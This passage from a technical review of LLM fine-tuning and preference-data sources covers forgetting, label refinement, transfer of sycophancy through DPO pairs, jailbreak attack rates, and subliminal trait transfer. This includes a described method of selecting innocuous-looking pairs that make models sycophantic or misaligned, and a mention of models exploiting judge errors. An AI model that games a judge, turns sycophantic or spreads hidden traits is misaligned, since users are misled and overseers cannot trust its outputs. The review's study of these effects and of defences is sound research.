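A model that trains on its own current answers may need less protection. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) compared GRPO with ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained models on one task at a time, then measured accuracy on the other tasks, a math test and two safety tests. Each cell below gives the change on the trained task, then the average change on the others, in percentage points.

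| Method | Model | Countdown | General knowledge | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Llama 3.1 8B | +25.5 / −36.4 | +11.1 / −38.5 | +25.2 / −27.8 |
| Fine-tuning | Qwen 2.5 7B | +10.4 / −29.2 | +9.4 / −14.6 | +24.2 / −5.6 |
| GRPO | Llama 3.1 8B | +60.4 / +0.5 | +14.6 / +0.2 | +18.4 / −3.4 |
| GRPO | Qwen 2.5 7B | +29.2 / +0.3 | +8.4 / −0.2 | +17.0 / −0.2 |
| REINFORCE | Llama 3.1 8B | +7.5 / +0.8 | +8.6 / +0.1 | +17.8 / −7.7 |
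| REINFORCE | Qwen 2.5 7B | +11.9 / +0.1 | +6.4 / +0.6 | +5.7 / −2.9 |

Their explanation starts from the two directions of the KL divergence. Fine-tuning averages over the ideal model's answers, so it heavily penalizes a model for missing any of them. Reinforcement learning averages over the model's own answers, so it penalizes those the ideal model would rarely give. Fine-tuning is usually expected to forget less because it spreads probability widely while reinforcement learning concentrates it.

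Chen, Razin and colleagues tested this expectation with bell curves, one representing old knowledge and another the new task. The expectation held when the model was a single curve that had to stretch or move. By the time the model's overlap with the new task had grown by 0.9, its overlap with the old knowledge had fallen by 0.64 under the fine-tuning objective and by 0.70 under the reinforcement-learning objective. The result reversed when the model had two curves. The fine-tuning objective pulled probability out of the old curve to cover the new task, which reduced overlap with the old knowledge by 0.12, while reinforcement learning moved the second curve to the new task and left the first almost unchanged. The two-curve case is probably more realistic because a language model can do many different things, but extending the result to language models is an analogy, not a proof.

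GRPO differs from fine-tuning in three respects, and they tested each one:

- **The KL penalty.** Removing it made little difference, except when Llama models learned instruction following.
- **The advantage.** REINFORCE, an older algorithm without GRPO's group comparison, usually learned less but forgot almost as little.
- **The source of the answers.** Fine-tuning on correct answers that the model wrote at the start of each pass caused little or no forgetting. Fine-tuning on correct answers from the starting model alone caused a lot.

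The answers therefore don't have to be perfectly current. This is encouraging for iterative DPO, where each round trains on answers from the start of that round, but none of these experiments used DPO.

Others have found a similar pattern. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), fine-tuning on successful answers from a model acting as its own teacher gave lower coding accuracy and more forgetting than on-policy training. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) traced the difference to a 3-billion-parameter model's internal circuits, more of which survived reinforcement learning than fine-tuning. That model also learned the new task more slowly under reinforcement learning, which might partly explain why it forgot less, but not fully, since GRPO in the table often learned more than fine-tuning did.

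The most direct challenge is *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026), which reports that ordinary fine-tuning on outside answers can also teach a model without much forgetting if developers choose training settings for both learning and retention. Chen, Razin and colleagues had tried a learning rate ten times lower, which reduced forgetting, but the model never reached the same accuracy on the new task, even after ten passes. A wider search over settings might close some of that gap, so training on the model's current answers looks like a dependable way to avoid forgetting, but perhaps not the only one.

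### Text the model writes to protect itself

Developers often can't replay pretraining data because most companies don't publish it. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) had the model write substitute text before fine-tuning. For a 205-million-parameter model learning math, this text prevented forgetting about as well as the real pretraining data.

They also tested Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, whose pretraining data is private. Given only the marker that opens a document, it writes passages that look like pretraining text, such as a history of the Cinderella story or the first lines of a Python program. The researchers fine-tuned it on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. For protection, they used either the model's own passages or public pretraining text collected for a different model, OLMo 3. They tried two methods with each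 source, either training the model to imitate the text or using a KL penalty to keep its predictions on the text close to those it made before fine-tuning.

The KL penalty almost eliminated forgetting with either kind of text, but imitating the OLMo text caused more forgetting than using no protection. For example, if the original model expects a certain word 60% of the time in some context, but the word appears there 30% of the time in the OLMo text, imitation pulls the prediction toward 30%. This gives the model one more thing to learn. The KL penalty holds the prediction at 60%, using the passage only as context for comparing the model's predictions with the original's.

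The choice of samples may explain why these results differ from those of Chen, Razin and colleagues, who found that samples from the starting model did not prevent forgetting. Their samples were answers to the new task, so they contained nothing about the abilities at risk, while the passages in the Verilog experiment covered much of what the model could already write.

The quality of the model's own text matters too. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained models on a series of tasks and replayed their own answers to earlier ones. In the hardest case, scores on earlier tasks fell by an average of 13.9 points without replay, 2.3 with a 1% replay budget and 0.65 with a 10% budget. At 1%, the drop was 46% smaller than with ordinary replay of stored examples. But replaying the model's low-scoring answers was worse than ordinary replay. This seems to support the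 need for good answers at least as much as it supports the paper's conclusion that the benefit comes from using the model's own answers.

A developer with access to the original data can use both kinds of text. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes further training of Nemotron 3 Super, an open model, on a mixture that includes new outputs from the unmodified model and some of its original post-training data.

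Replay can't help if the model has no spare capacity. After Marek and colleagues trained a model with 6 million parameters on 17,000 tokens per parameter, it could learn Spanish only by getting worse at English, however they set the penalty. Some small commercial-style models are trained on even more text per parameter. Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 50 million parameters, so it is unclear how soon larger ones would reach that limit.

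### Replacing unreliable human answers

Human answers can also be wrong, and a model that imitates them learns the mistakes. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, studied what to do when both the example answers and the judge are unreliable. They mostly used small models to stand in for error-prone people and trained larger models on the small models' answers. The larger models became more accurate than the examples but still copied some of the errors.

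DPO with the unreliable judge then did little to help. When $\beta$ was small, the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, and when $\beta$ was large, it couldn't move far enough to unlearn the errors it had copied. Iterative label refinement spends the same kind of comparisons on repairing the examples:

1. Split the examples into two halves and fine-tune a separate model on each.
2. Have each model answer the prompts from the half it did not see, so that it can't repeat memorized mistakes.
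3. Have the judge compare each new answer with the existing example.
4. Replace the examples that lose, up to 15% of the dataset per round, starting with the judge's most confident choices.
5. Fine-tune a new model from the base model on the revised dataset.

This beat DPO in all four simulated settings, which covered math, database queries and safe instruction following. When the examples and the judge were both reliable, DPO worked well and refinement was unnecessary.

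Ye and colleagues repeated the test with hired workers, who had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 answers and up to a minute for each comparison. Refinement again did better than DPO over two rounds. One worker explained "random forest", a machine-learning method, as a forest that doesn't appear on maps, and another worker chose the model's correct explanation over it.

The comparisons were essential. Replacing the same share of examples without asking the judge made the models worse. Ye and colleagues argue that the dataset improves as long as the judge picks the better answer more than half the time, but the threshold really depends on how good the two sources are. Suppose the model alone is right on $a$ prompts, the human alone is right on $b$, and the judge picks the right answer with probability $q$. Replacement gains $aq$ correct answers and loses $b(1-q)$, so it helps only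 if

$$q > \frac{b}{a+b}.$$

The table shows the net change in correct answers, ignoring the 15% cap.

| Only the model is right | Only the human is right | Replace every answer | Replace when a 70% accurate judge prefers the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | +100 | +110 |
| 150 | 150 | 0 | +60 |
| 100 | 200 | −100 | +10 |

In the last row, a judge who is right 60% of the time would cause a net loss of 20 correct answers. Keeping every human answer, as SPIN does, gives a change of zero in every row. That is the best choice only when the human answers are clearly better and the judge is poor.

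Human text therefore works as an anchor only where it is better than what the model would write. InstructGPT's pretraining text met that condition because reward training had made the model worse at the tasks the text supported. Human answers to users' prompts can be better than the model's on some prompts but not others, and they will be better less often as the model improves. It can also become harder to tell which answer is better. In the second round of the human study, the workers chose fewer of the model's answers. Ye and colleagues suggest that the model's answers may no longer have been better, or that they had become too complex for the workers to judge in the time they had.

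## Adding samples from other models

Developers often use answers from other language models because they cost far less than human-written ones. These answers can also add variety, since models write differently, and a stronger model can supply answers that the model being trained can't yet write. In the mixing experiments with UltraFeedback, such answers usually raised general benchmark scores, but their effect on safety can be very different.

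### A safety test of seven data sources

*More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared seven ways of building preference pairs. The experiments used six models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, two each from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. After fine-tuning each model on 50,000 general and 50,000 safety examples, the researchers built pairs for the same 10,000 prompts in each of the seven ways and trained the model on each set with DPO. They ran this comparison once with general prompts from UltraFeedback and once with safety prompts from SafeRLHF.

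With the general prompts, the source of the answers had little effect on average scores. Each model's average over five benchmarks varied by at most 2 points across the seven methods. Some scores on individual benchmarks varied more. Mistral 0.3 scored 37% on MMLU, a test of knowledge, when GPT-4o wrote the chosen answers, compared with 47% after training on the dataset's original pairs. Its TruthfulQA score was 50% instead of 39%.

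With the safety prompts, the source mattered a great deal. Wang and colleagues gave each trained model 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set. GPT-4o scored the replies from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. The table shows the percentage of successful attacks, so lower is better.

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Llama 2 | Llama 3.1 | Mistral 0.1 | Mistral 0.3 | Qwen 2 | Qwen 2.5 | Average |
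|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset answer that people preferred | Model's own | 51 | 64 | 31 | 56 | 69 | 68 | 57 |
| GPT-4o's | Model's own | 53 | 56 | 30 | 52 | 66 | 66 | 54 |
| A larger open model's | Model's own | 47 | 50 | 33 | 62 | 69 | 68 | 55 |
| Best from six small models | Worst from the same pool | 39 | 26 | 3 | 17 | 45 | 40 | 28 |
| Best from eleven models | Worst from the same pool | 25 | 30 | 4 | 5 | 30 | 39 | 22 |
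| Dataset answer that people preferred | Dataset answer that people rejected | 22 | 27 | 4 | 25 | 35 | 41 | 26 |
| Model's own best | Model's own worst | 10 | 16 | 1 | 3 | 27 | 29 | 14 |

A reward model picked the best and worst answers in the two pools and in the last row. Training on the model's own answers gave the lowest attack rate for all six models. Mixed pools gave the next lowest, and pairing the model's own answer with one from another source gave by far the highest. The pattern was the same on a second set of safety prompts.

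With only 100 requests, a rate near 50% typically varies by about 5 points by chance. The difference between 27% and 30% for Qwen 2 therefore means little, but chance can't explain gaps of 40 points. The ranking at the top is less certain because a second measure reverses it. When Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the reply lacked stock refusal phrases, the average success rate was 36% with the pool of eleven models and 54% with the models' own answers. This measure is cruder because it misses refusals in unusual words, so the pool's rate may be lower because it taught more conventional refusals.

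Wang and colleagues conclude that models learn safety better from their own answers than from those of stronger models or humans. The part about humans doesn't follow, because by their own account the SafeRLHF answers came from versions of Alpaca, a small open model, and people only chose between them. Their table also omits the attack rates before DPO, so it doesn't show whether the worst methods made the models less safe or just failed to make them safer.

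### Learning who wrote the answer

The paper attributes this result to a shortcut in DPO training. If GPT-4o writes every chosen answer and the model being trained writes every rejected one, the two sets also differ in style. The model can then lower its loss by writing more like GPT-4o, without learning what makes an answer safe.

The loss curves fit this explanation. When GPT-4o's answers were the chosen ones, the loss fell almost to zero within a few steps and stayed there, whereas it fell slowly when both answers came from the model itself. At a loss of 0.01, a DPO pair's gradient has only 2% of its initial weight. If the model reaches that loss by copying a style, little gradient remains for learning anything else.

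Wang and colleagues then measured how easy it was to tell chosen answers from rejected ones. They trained a linear classifier, a simple program that adds up weighted features of an answer, to score chosen answers 1 and rejected answers 0. The scores clustered at the two ends with almost no overlap when GPT-4o's answers were used, but overlapped much more with the model's own answers. Across all models and methods, attack rates were lowest at a moderate level of separation, which they call a "sweet spot". They reason that very easy pairs encourage shortcuts, while pairs that are nearly impossible to separate may contain too little information about safety.

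These tests show that DPO could have used a shortcut, but they don't show that it did. A real difference in safety can also be easy to detect, since a refusal looks nothing like instructions for breaking into a computer. The loss would then fall quickly because the model was learning that difference. The sweet spot is hard to interpret too, because the methods with the most separable pairs were also the ones in which no judge compared the two answers.

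They also tried to find the feature that revealed who wrote each answer. The attack rate was 51% with the dataset's preferred answers. It was 49% after they equalised the average lengths of the two sides, 60% after they removed stray formatting, and 53% when they kept only pairs whose answers were equally relevant to the prompt. None of these changes helped. The model may have relied on some other cue, or on many weak ones together, or the shortcut may not be the main problem.

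The lack of a judge is another possible explanation. As in SPIN, the model's own answer is always the rejected one, so its refusals are rejected too. Suppose the model refuses 80% of harmful requests and the source of the chosen answers refuses 70%. By Pan and colleagues' formula, ideal DPO training at $\beta = 0.1$ would reduce the model's refusals to about 2%. Real training stops far short of that, but it still pushes refusals down, and this effect has nothing to do with style. Wang and colleagues describe variants in which a reward model ranks the stronger answer against the model's own. Safety results for those variants would help separate the two explanations, but their full table of safety results omits them.

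### Weak answers that improve a stronger model

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* proposes that a model can also learn from two answers that are both worse than its own, as long as one is better than the other. The difference between them indicates a direction for improvement, and the model can move further in that direction than either answer.

A toy experiment shows this. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct used an average of 5.9 bold headings per answer. Fine-tuning on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, as one would expect from imitation. But DPO on pairs with three headings in the preferred answer and two in the rejected one raised it to 81, because nothing in the pairs indicated when to stop adding headings. The model turned nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the pairs lowered the average to 1.1, and pairs with three headings in both answers left it almost unchanged at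 6.1.

The main experiment trained Tulu-3-8B-SFT on pairs where the preferred answer was chosen by which model wrote each answer. A small model's answers were preferred to those of an even smaller model from the same family. The table shows averages over 11 benchmarks.

| Preference data | Chosen writer's own score | Score after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | no data | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
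| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tulu 3's preference data | several strong models | 63.0 |

Training on the best weak pairs worked as well as training on Tulu 3's own data, for which GPT-4o had judged answers from much larger models. In the paper's tests, imitating weaker models made the trained model worse. *Olmo 3* reports the same contrast with answers from a stronger model. Imitating a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers hurt a model that had already trained on better data, but learning to prefer those answers to a 0.6-billion-parameter model's improved its mathematics and coding.

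The researchers built datasets from all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models, and GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 5. The trained model improved as the rating gap between chosen and rejected answers grew to about 0.55, then levelled off. Two datasets made it worse. In both, a 72-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen answers and a 14- or 32-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected ones. DPO lowered the probability of both answers in these pairs. Since even the rejected answers were much better than the trained model's own, the model was probably unlearning good behaviour.

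The paper also proves a version of the idea for logistic regression. Here a model is a direction $\theta$ in a space with many dimensions. It sorts points by which side of a dividing plane they fall on, and its accuracy depends on the angle between $\theta$ and the true direction. Training on the labels of a better teacher $\theta_c$ over those of a worse one $\theta_r$ moves the student along the difference between them:

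$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_0 + \lambda\left(\frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|} - \frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}\right),$$

where $\lambda$ grows with the length of training. Each teacher points partly in the true direction and partly in some wrong one. The better teacher contains more of the true direction, so some of it remains after the subtraction. In a space with many dimensions, the wrong part rarely coincides with the student's existing mistakes. For a student that is 80% accurate and randomly drawn teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, the paper calculates that at least 90% of teacher pairs help once there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

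However, the improvement can be very small. If the teachers' errors are unrelated to each other and to the student's, the best choice of $\lambda$ raises the student only from 80% to 80.2%. If the two teachers err in the same direction, most of their error cancels in the subtraction, and the student can reach 87%. This may be a reason to pair siblings, which were trained on similar data and probably make similar mistakes. The main recipe always pairs siblings, so its results don't show whether unrelated writers would do worse.

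### What the two writers differ in

*More is Less* and delta learning are compatible if DPO learns whatever distinguishes the model that produced the chosen responses from the one that produced the rejected responses. A larger model usually reasons better than a smaller one from the same family, so general scores rise. But it isn't necessarily better at resisting attacks, and the training objective doesn't separate the two traits.

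The safety tests in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* support this in part. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that wrote the best chosen answers was less resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) than the smaller Qwen model, scoring 57.6 against 71.1. Training on this pair lowered the Tulu model's resistance from 90.1 to 74.7. But Tulu's resistance also fell, to 82.0, with a Llama pair in which the larger model was more resistant than the smaller one, by 80.5 to 74.4. With Tulu 3's own data, it fell to 79.1. The paper suggests that the shared prompts may be the cause, since few of them bring out differences in safety. Tulu's ability to refuse openly harmful requests barely changed in any of these runs.

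Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found stronger evidence that DPO picks up unintended differences. They asked models factual questions the models could answer correctly, objected to the answers, and counted it as sycophancy if a model then switched to a wrong answer. OLMo 3's 7-billion-parameter model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards.

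Half of OLMo's preference data consisted of pairs in which Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen answer and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected one. The larger model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the smaller. Training on these pairs alone raised OLMo's rate to 35%, while training on the same text with the chosen and rejected labels swapped lowered it to 0.6%.

Pan and colleagues' ratio formula predicts this kind of effect. Blank and colleagues trained 15 models on pairs from different writers and compared each model's sycophancy with

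$$\ln\frac{s_C}{s_R},$$

where $s_C$ and $s_R$ are the rates for the chosen and rejected writers. This one number explained 76% of the variation. Imitating the chosen answers without the rejected ones produced less than half of DPO's increase, so the contrast between the writers mattered more than the chosen writer's own habits.

The pairs looked harmless. Only 4% contained more than one exchange with the user. The user corrected a fact in only 11 cases, and none of those showed the model giving in to a false objection. Removing up to 60,000 pairs flagged by a data-attribution method made little difference, apparently because the signal was spread thinly over the whole dataset.

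Training only on OLMo 3's GPT-ranked pairs, whose answers came from a mixed pool of 23 models, increased sycophancy less than half as much as training on pairs with fixed writers. Capable models still tend to win such comparisons and tend to be more sycophantic, but no single model writes all the preferred or all the rejected answers. *More is Less* found the same order for attack rates, which were highest with fixed writers, lower with mixed pools, and lowest with the model's own answers.

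A developer can therefore get the benefits of delta learning and still end up with a less safe model. The safety scores of the models that write the samples are worth checking before training, along with their general ability. For safety prompts, using the current model's own answers as both the chosen and rejected responses prevents it from telling them apart by which model wrote them, so the contrast comes from the judge's choice.

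### When two models train on each other

So far, the other models have stayed fixed. But models also learn from each other as they change, for example when developers collect training text that contains the output of other companies' latest models. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* analyses this with two models. In each round, a model trains on three kinds of data:

- Real data, whose distribution never changes.
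- Model-made samples that nobody has selected.
- Model-made samples that people have selected.

The three shares add up to 1. Another share is the fraction of model-made samples that come from the other model. Each model has its own users, so the people selecting samples for one may want something different from those selecting for the other.

The paper proves that if real data makes up more than some threshold share of both models' training, the pair converges to the same stable point wherever it starts. Each round multiplies the distance to that point by at most a constant $\kappa < 1$. Increasing the real share lowers $\kappa$ because the training data then depend less on the models' latest outputs. The proof assumes a loss with a single minimum, which neural networks don't have, so the threshold can't be used to recommend a mixing share.

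In the loop with one model and a fixed judge, more selection raised the judge's reward. With two models, it can lower it. The paper calls a model's response to more selection of its own data self-influence, and the other model's response cross-influence. At the stable point, self-influence is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \lambda} = \frac{1}{1-\lambda}\,\big\langle \nabla J,\; S\,u \big\rangle.$$

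Here $\lambda$ is the share of selected data and $J$ is the average reward. The vector $u$ is the direction in which the selected data would move the model, and $\nabla J$ is the direction that would raise the reward fastest. The matrix $S$ accounts for the effects of the two models responding to each other. Even if $u$ points towards higher reward, $S$ can turn it towards lower reward. Cross-influence has the same form, but uses the other model's reward and an extra matrix that carries the change from one model to the other.

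For example, suppose people select accurate captions for a text model, and those captions also tend to be flowery. Selection alone would make the captions 1 unit more accurate and 2 units more flowery. An image model then trains on the captions and misreads flowery ones, and its worse images reduce the accuracy of later captions by 0.8 units for each unit of floweriness. If the models affect each other in no other way, the captions settle at 2 units more flowery, and their accuracy changes by $1 - 0.8 \times 2 = -0.6$ units, even though people selected for accuracy.

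The paper gives its own text-and-image example, in which selection pushes the text model 1 unit in the right direction but moves the stable point half a unit in the wrong direction. With the example's numbers, however, the loop never reaches that point, because small departures from it grow by up to 64% each time an effect passes through both models and back. A later 24-dimensional simulation does settle. Under strong interaction, more selection for one model lowered the other model's reward in that simulation, but the first model's own reward still rose in the cases tested.

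An experiment with image models did produce the effect on a model's own reward. The researchers trained two models on CIFAR-10 photographs, rewarding one for warm colours and the other for cool ones. Each round used 8,000 images, half real and half selected. They then gave the warm model 2,000 more selected images per round, which raised its selected share to 60%.

Images from the cool model raised the warm model's reward when they made up at most 30% of its synthetic images, but lowered it in a setting where they made up a larger share. The cool model's reward fell close to zero or below when 40% or more of its synthetic images came from the warm model. When each model took most of its synthetic images from the other, neither developed a strong colour, and their output drifted back towards the real photographs.

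This result is less surprising than the theory suggests. The warm model's extra images included many from a model with the opposite preference, so they may have trained it in the wrong direction. A higher reward also didn't mean better pictures, because the easiest way to score well was to produce an image of nearly one colour. The experiment is a good reason to check where selected data came from, but it doesn't show how often selection backfires in ordinary training.

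In the only language experiment, two small Qwen models, one for summarising articles and one for paraphrasing short texts, trained entirely on each other's output. Each model's rewards barely changed on its own task but improved on the other model's type of input. The researchers conclude that an evaluation limited to a model's own task can miss the influence of another model. A developer who adds a peer's samples would therefore need to test the model on the kind of prompts the peer answered, as well as on the intended task.

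### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Sycophancy spread through ordinary-looking answers, but a trait can pass between models even through numbers. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the basic procedure:

1. A teacher model receives an instruction to love cats, and then continues sequences of random numbers.
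2. A filter removes every output that contains anything except numbers.
3. A student model trains on the remaining sequences, without seeing the instruction.
4. The researchers ask the student to name its favourite animal, and it sometimes says a cat.

The effect depends heavily on what the models have in common. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found transfer only when teacher and student shared a base model or behaved very similarly. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) trained a Qwen student on numbers from an OLMo teacher and found no transfer. The student named cats 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.0% before training. One hypothesis is that making one token more likely also makes certain unrelated tokens more likely. If each family of models has its own pattern of such links, a student from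 another family could not pick up the trait.

Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is an artifact of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that freezes the model's weights and trains a small set of additional ones. In their Qwen experiments, an untrained student named wolves in 8.9% of answers. After training on numbers generated by a teacher that favored wolves, it did so in 20.8% of answers with a small LoRA update, 50.4% with a medium one and 10.3% with a very large one. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also mostly disappeared when the system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation) differed between training and testing. OpenAI's models showed the effect too, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

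Other work from 2026 shows that the effect is fragile but not rare. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* found it in eight new fine-tuning tasks, and *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* found that related traits tend to transfer together. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, the teacher paraphrased ordinary text instead of writing numbers. A preference for dolphins became 19 points more common in the student when the text was unrelated to dolphins, and 18 points more common when it contradicted the preference.

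Vo and colleagues tested whether a trait can survive many rounds. They trained a Qwen model to prefer owls, then used numbers it generated to train a fresh copy of the original model. That copy's numbers were used to train the next copy, and so on for ten generations. The first model mentioned owls in every test answer, the next in 55.6% and the tenth in 21.1%. The original model never mentioned them. The researchers chose two of the three starting models because most of their output passed the number filter, so these were favourable cases.

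When Vo and colleagues removed the default system prompt, the tenth generation stopped mentioning owls, but its internal activity still showed a shift towards the owl-loving models, so a test of behaviour alone would have missed the shift.

### What filtering can catch

These results weaken the case for filtering outside samples by reading them. A filter can remove harmful answers and obvious instructions, but not a trait that no single sample displays. Subliminal learning is most concerning with samples from models that share the trained model's starting point, including its own earlier versions. Samples from another model family look safer in this respect.

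That is less reassuring for preference pairs. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) studies a method by Aden-Ali and colleagues that selects pairs from an ordinary dataset to promote a chosen trait. The selected pairs look unrelated to the trait, but training on them with DPO made several different student models more sycophantic or misaligned. Someone has to select the pairs deliberately, so the risk comes more from untrusted datasets than from accidental transfer.

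The same paper offers a possible check called SALVE, which searches for an instruction that would make a model favour the chosen answers in the dataset. This instruction can reveal what a model would learn from the data. SALVE detected the hidden traits in the selected pairs and almost always returned a generic instruction for randomly selected pairs. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* reports a method that can identify and block the transfer of animal preferences without harming the model's performance on the task it is learning.

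Testing the source is simpler. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests recording which model produced each sample and checking that model for unwanted traits. For preference pairs, the results of Blank and colleagues suggest checking both the model that wrote the chosen response and the one that wrote the rejected response, then comparing how often each shows the trait. A mild fault in the chosen response's model can do more damage when the other model hardly has it. The judge may need the same check. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) studies whether a biased judge can pass on its preference just by ranking a neutral model's answers. If so, the bias could spread even when a developer uses no outside text.

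## How repeated rounds change a model's values

A slightly biased judge may shift a model a little and then stop, or push it further every round. In iterative DPO, which of these happens depends largely on the reference model in the loss. Some pipelines keep the original reference throughout, while others, such as DICE, replace it with the latest model each round.

### Fixed and refreshed references

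Suppose the judge's rewards never change and its noisy choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. Averaged over those choices, the DPO loss for two answers is lowest when the model's implied reward gap equals the judge's:

$$\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}=r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2).$$

If the reward gap that the model implies between two answers is too small, the comparisons that the better answer wins widen it, and if the gap is too large, the occasional comparisons that the worse answer wins narrow it. The only model that implies the correct gap for every pair is the ideal model under the KL objective, proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\,r/\beta}$.

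That formula doesn't depend on the weights a round starts from, so with a fixed reference, every round has the same solution. Later rounds can estimate it more accurately but can't change it.

If each round instead uses the previous round's model as its reference, the factors multiply. After $T$ rounds,

$$\pi_T(y\mid x)\propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\,T\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model. Five refreshed rounds at $\beta = 0.1$ have the same ideal result as one round at $\beta = 0.02$.

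For example, suppose a model gives the preferred of two answers 10% of the time, and the reward gap equals $\beta$. Each round then sets the odds of the preferred answer to $e$, or about 2.7, times its odds under the reference. With a fixed reference, the preferred answer's share rises to 23% in the first round and stays there. With a reference refreshed after each round, its share rises to 23%, 45%, 69%, 86% and 94% over five rounds.

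In real runs, the contrast is smaller at first because training stops well short of the ideal solution. A model that gets only part of the way to that solution each round will keep changing for several rounds, even with a fixed reference.

The formula also doesn't depend on where the answers came from. If a judge ranks every pair and its choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, adding base-model answers to the pairs doesn't change the ideal result. Imitating the winners is different, because there a 20% share of reference samples held a trait at 73% instead of letting it approach 100%. In DPO the reference model is the anchor, and ranked outside samples only affect how well the model learns the judge's preferences.

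### When the source of the samples matters

*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) proves that the ideal DPO solution doesn't depend on the sampling source only when the preferences fit a Bradley-Terry model exactly. Human preferences often don't fit one, for instance when some people care most about accuracy and others about brevity.

In the general case, the ideal update raises an answer's probability according to its average win rate against the answers in the data. Suppose people prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 95% of the time. If the samples that aren't C are split evenly between A and B, B has a higher average win rate than A once C makes up more than 22% of the data, even though A beats both B and C head-to-head. A developer who adds many weak base-model answers like C could therefore change which of two good answers the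 model learns to favor without any change in people's preferences.

Chen and colleagues show that no single sampling source avoids such reversals for every set of preferences. For IPO, a relative of DPO and the focus of most of their analysis, they also prove that reversals can't happen when preferences are "strongly transitive". Preferences are strongly transitive if the answers can be ranked so that, for any three, people prefer the first to the third at least as strongly as they prefer the first to the second or the second to the third. Any Bradley-Terry model has this property, but the example doesn't, because A beats C less often than B beats C.

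### A loop that changes its own samples and reference

They then analyze a loop in which the current model affects both the samples and the reference. Two settings control it. The mixing share $\alpha$ is the fraction of answers that come from a fixed outside source. The refresh share, written $f$ here, controls how closely the reference follows the current model, from $f = 0$ for a fixed reference to $f = 1$ for a fully refreshed one. With IPO, each round gives

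$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\propto \pi_t(y)^{f}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1-f}\,e^{\,w_t(y)/\beta}.$$

Here $w_t(y)$ is the average win rate of answer $y$ against the mixture of current and outside answers. (The paper uses different letters, and its $\beta$ is the reciprocal of this one.)

The refresh share determines how much of the effect of earlier rounds carries forward. With fixed rewards and ideal DPO updates, the first round contributes a factor of $e^{r/\beta}$. Each later round keeps a fraction $f$ of the accumulated exponent and adds another $r/\beta$. Over many rounds, the exponent approaches $(r/\beta)(1 + f + f^2 + \dots) = r/(\beta(1-f))$, which is the same result as training against a fixed reference with a strength of $\beta(1-f)$. The table applies this to the answer that starts at 10%.

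| Refresh share $f$ | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23% | 23% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 44% | 45% |
| 0.8 | 23% | 76% | 94% |
| 0.9 | 23% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 1 | 23% | 94% | 100% |

Even a small remaining tie to the original model limits how far the model's values can drift, but with $f = 0.9$ the limit is too loose to be much use.

Chen and colleagues prove a similar result when preferences are strongly transitive and neighboring answers in the ranking differ in at least one matchup. With a fully refreshed reference, the model eventually gives only the top-ranked answer. Outside samples don't prevent this, because even if all the compared answers came from a fixed source, the top-ranked answer would still have the highest win rate, and refreshing the reference would add that advantage again every round.

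Outside samples are more useful when preferences form a cycle. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 80% of the time. If a model mostly writes A, C looks best because it beats A. The next model then writes more C, which makes B look best, and the cycle can continue. If outside samples steadily add all three answers to the data, no single answer gains such a large advantage.

The paper gives an exact condition for this case. If the judge picks the favored answer with probability $\tfrac12 + a$, small departures from an even split die out under DPO only when

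$$f^2+\frac{16\,a^2(1-\alpha)^2}{3\beta^2}<1.$$

With the 80% judge, $\beta = 0.1$ and a fixed reference, outside samples must make up more than 86% of the data. With $f = 0.9$ the requirement rises to 94%, and with a fully refreshed reference no share below 100% is enough. IPO is a quarter as sensitive to the share of current samples, so with a fixed reference it needs only 42% outside samples.

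For arbitrary preferences, the paper proves that the IPO loop settles if

$$f+\frac{(1-\alpha)\,d}{4\beta}<1,$$

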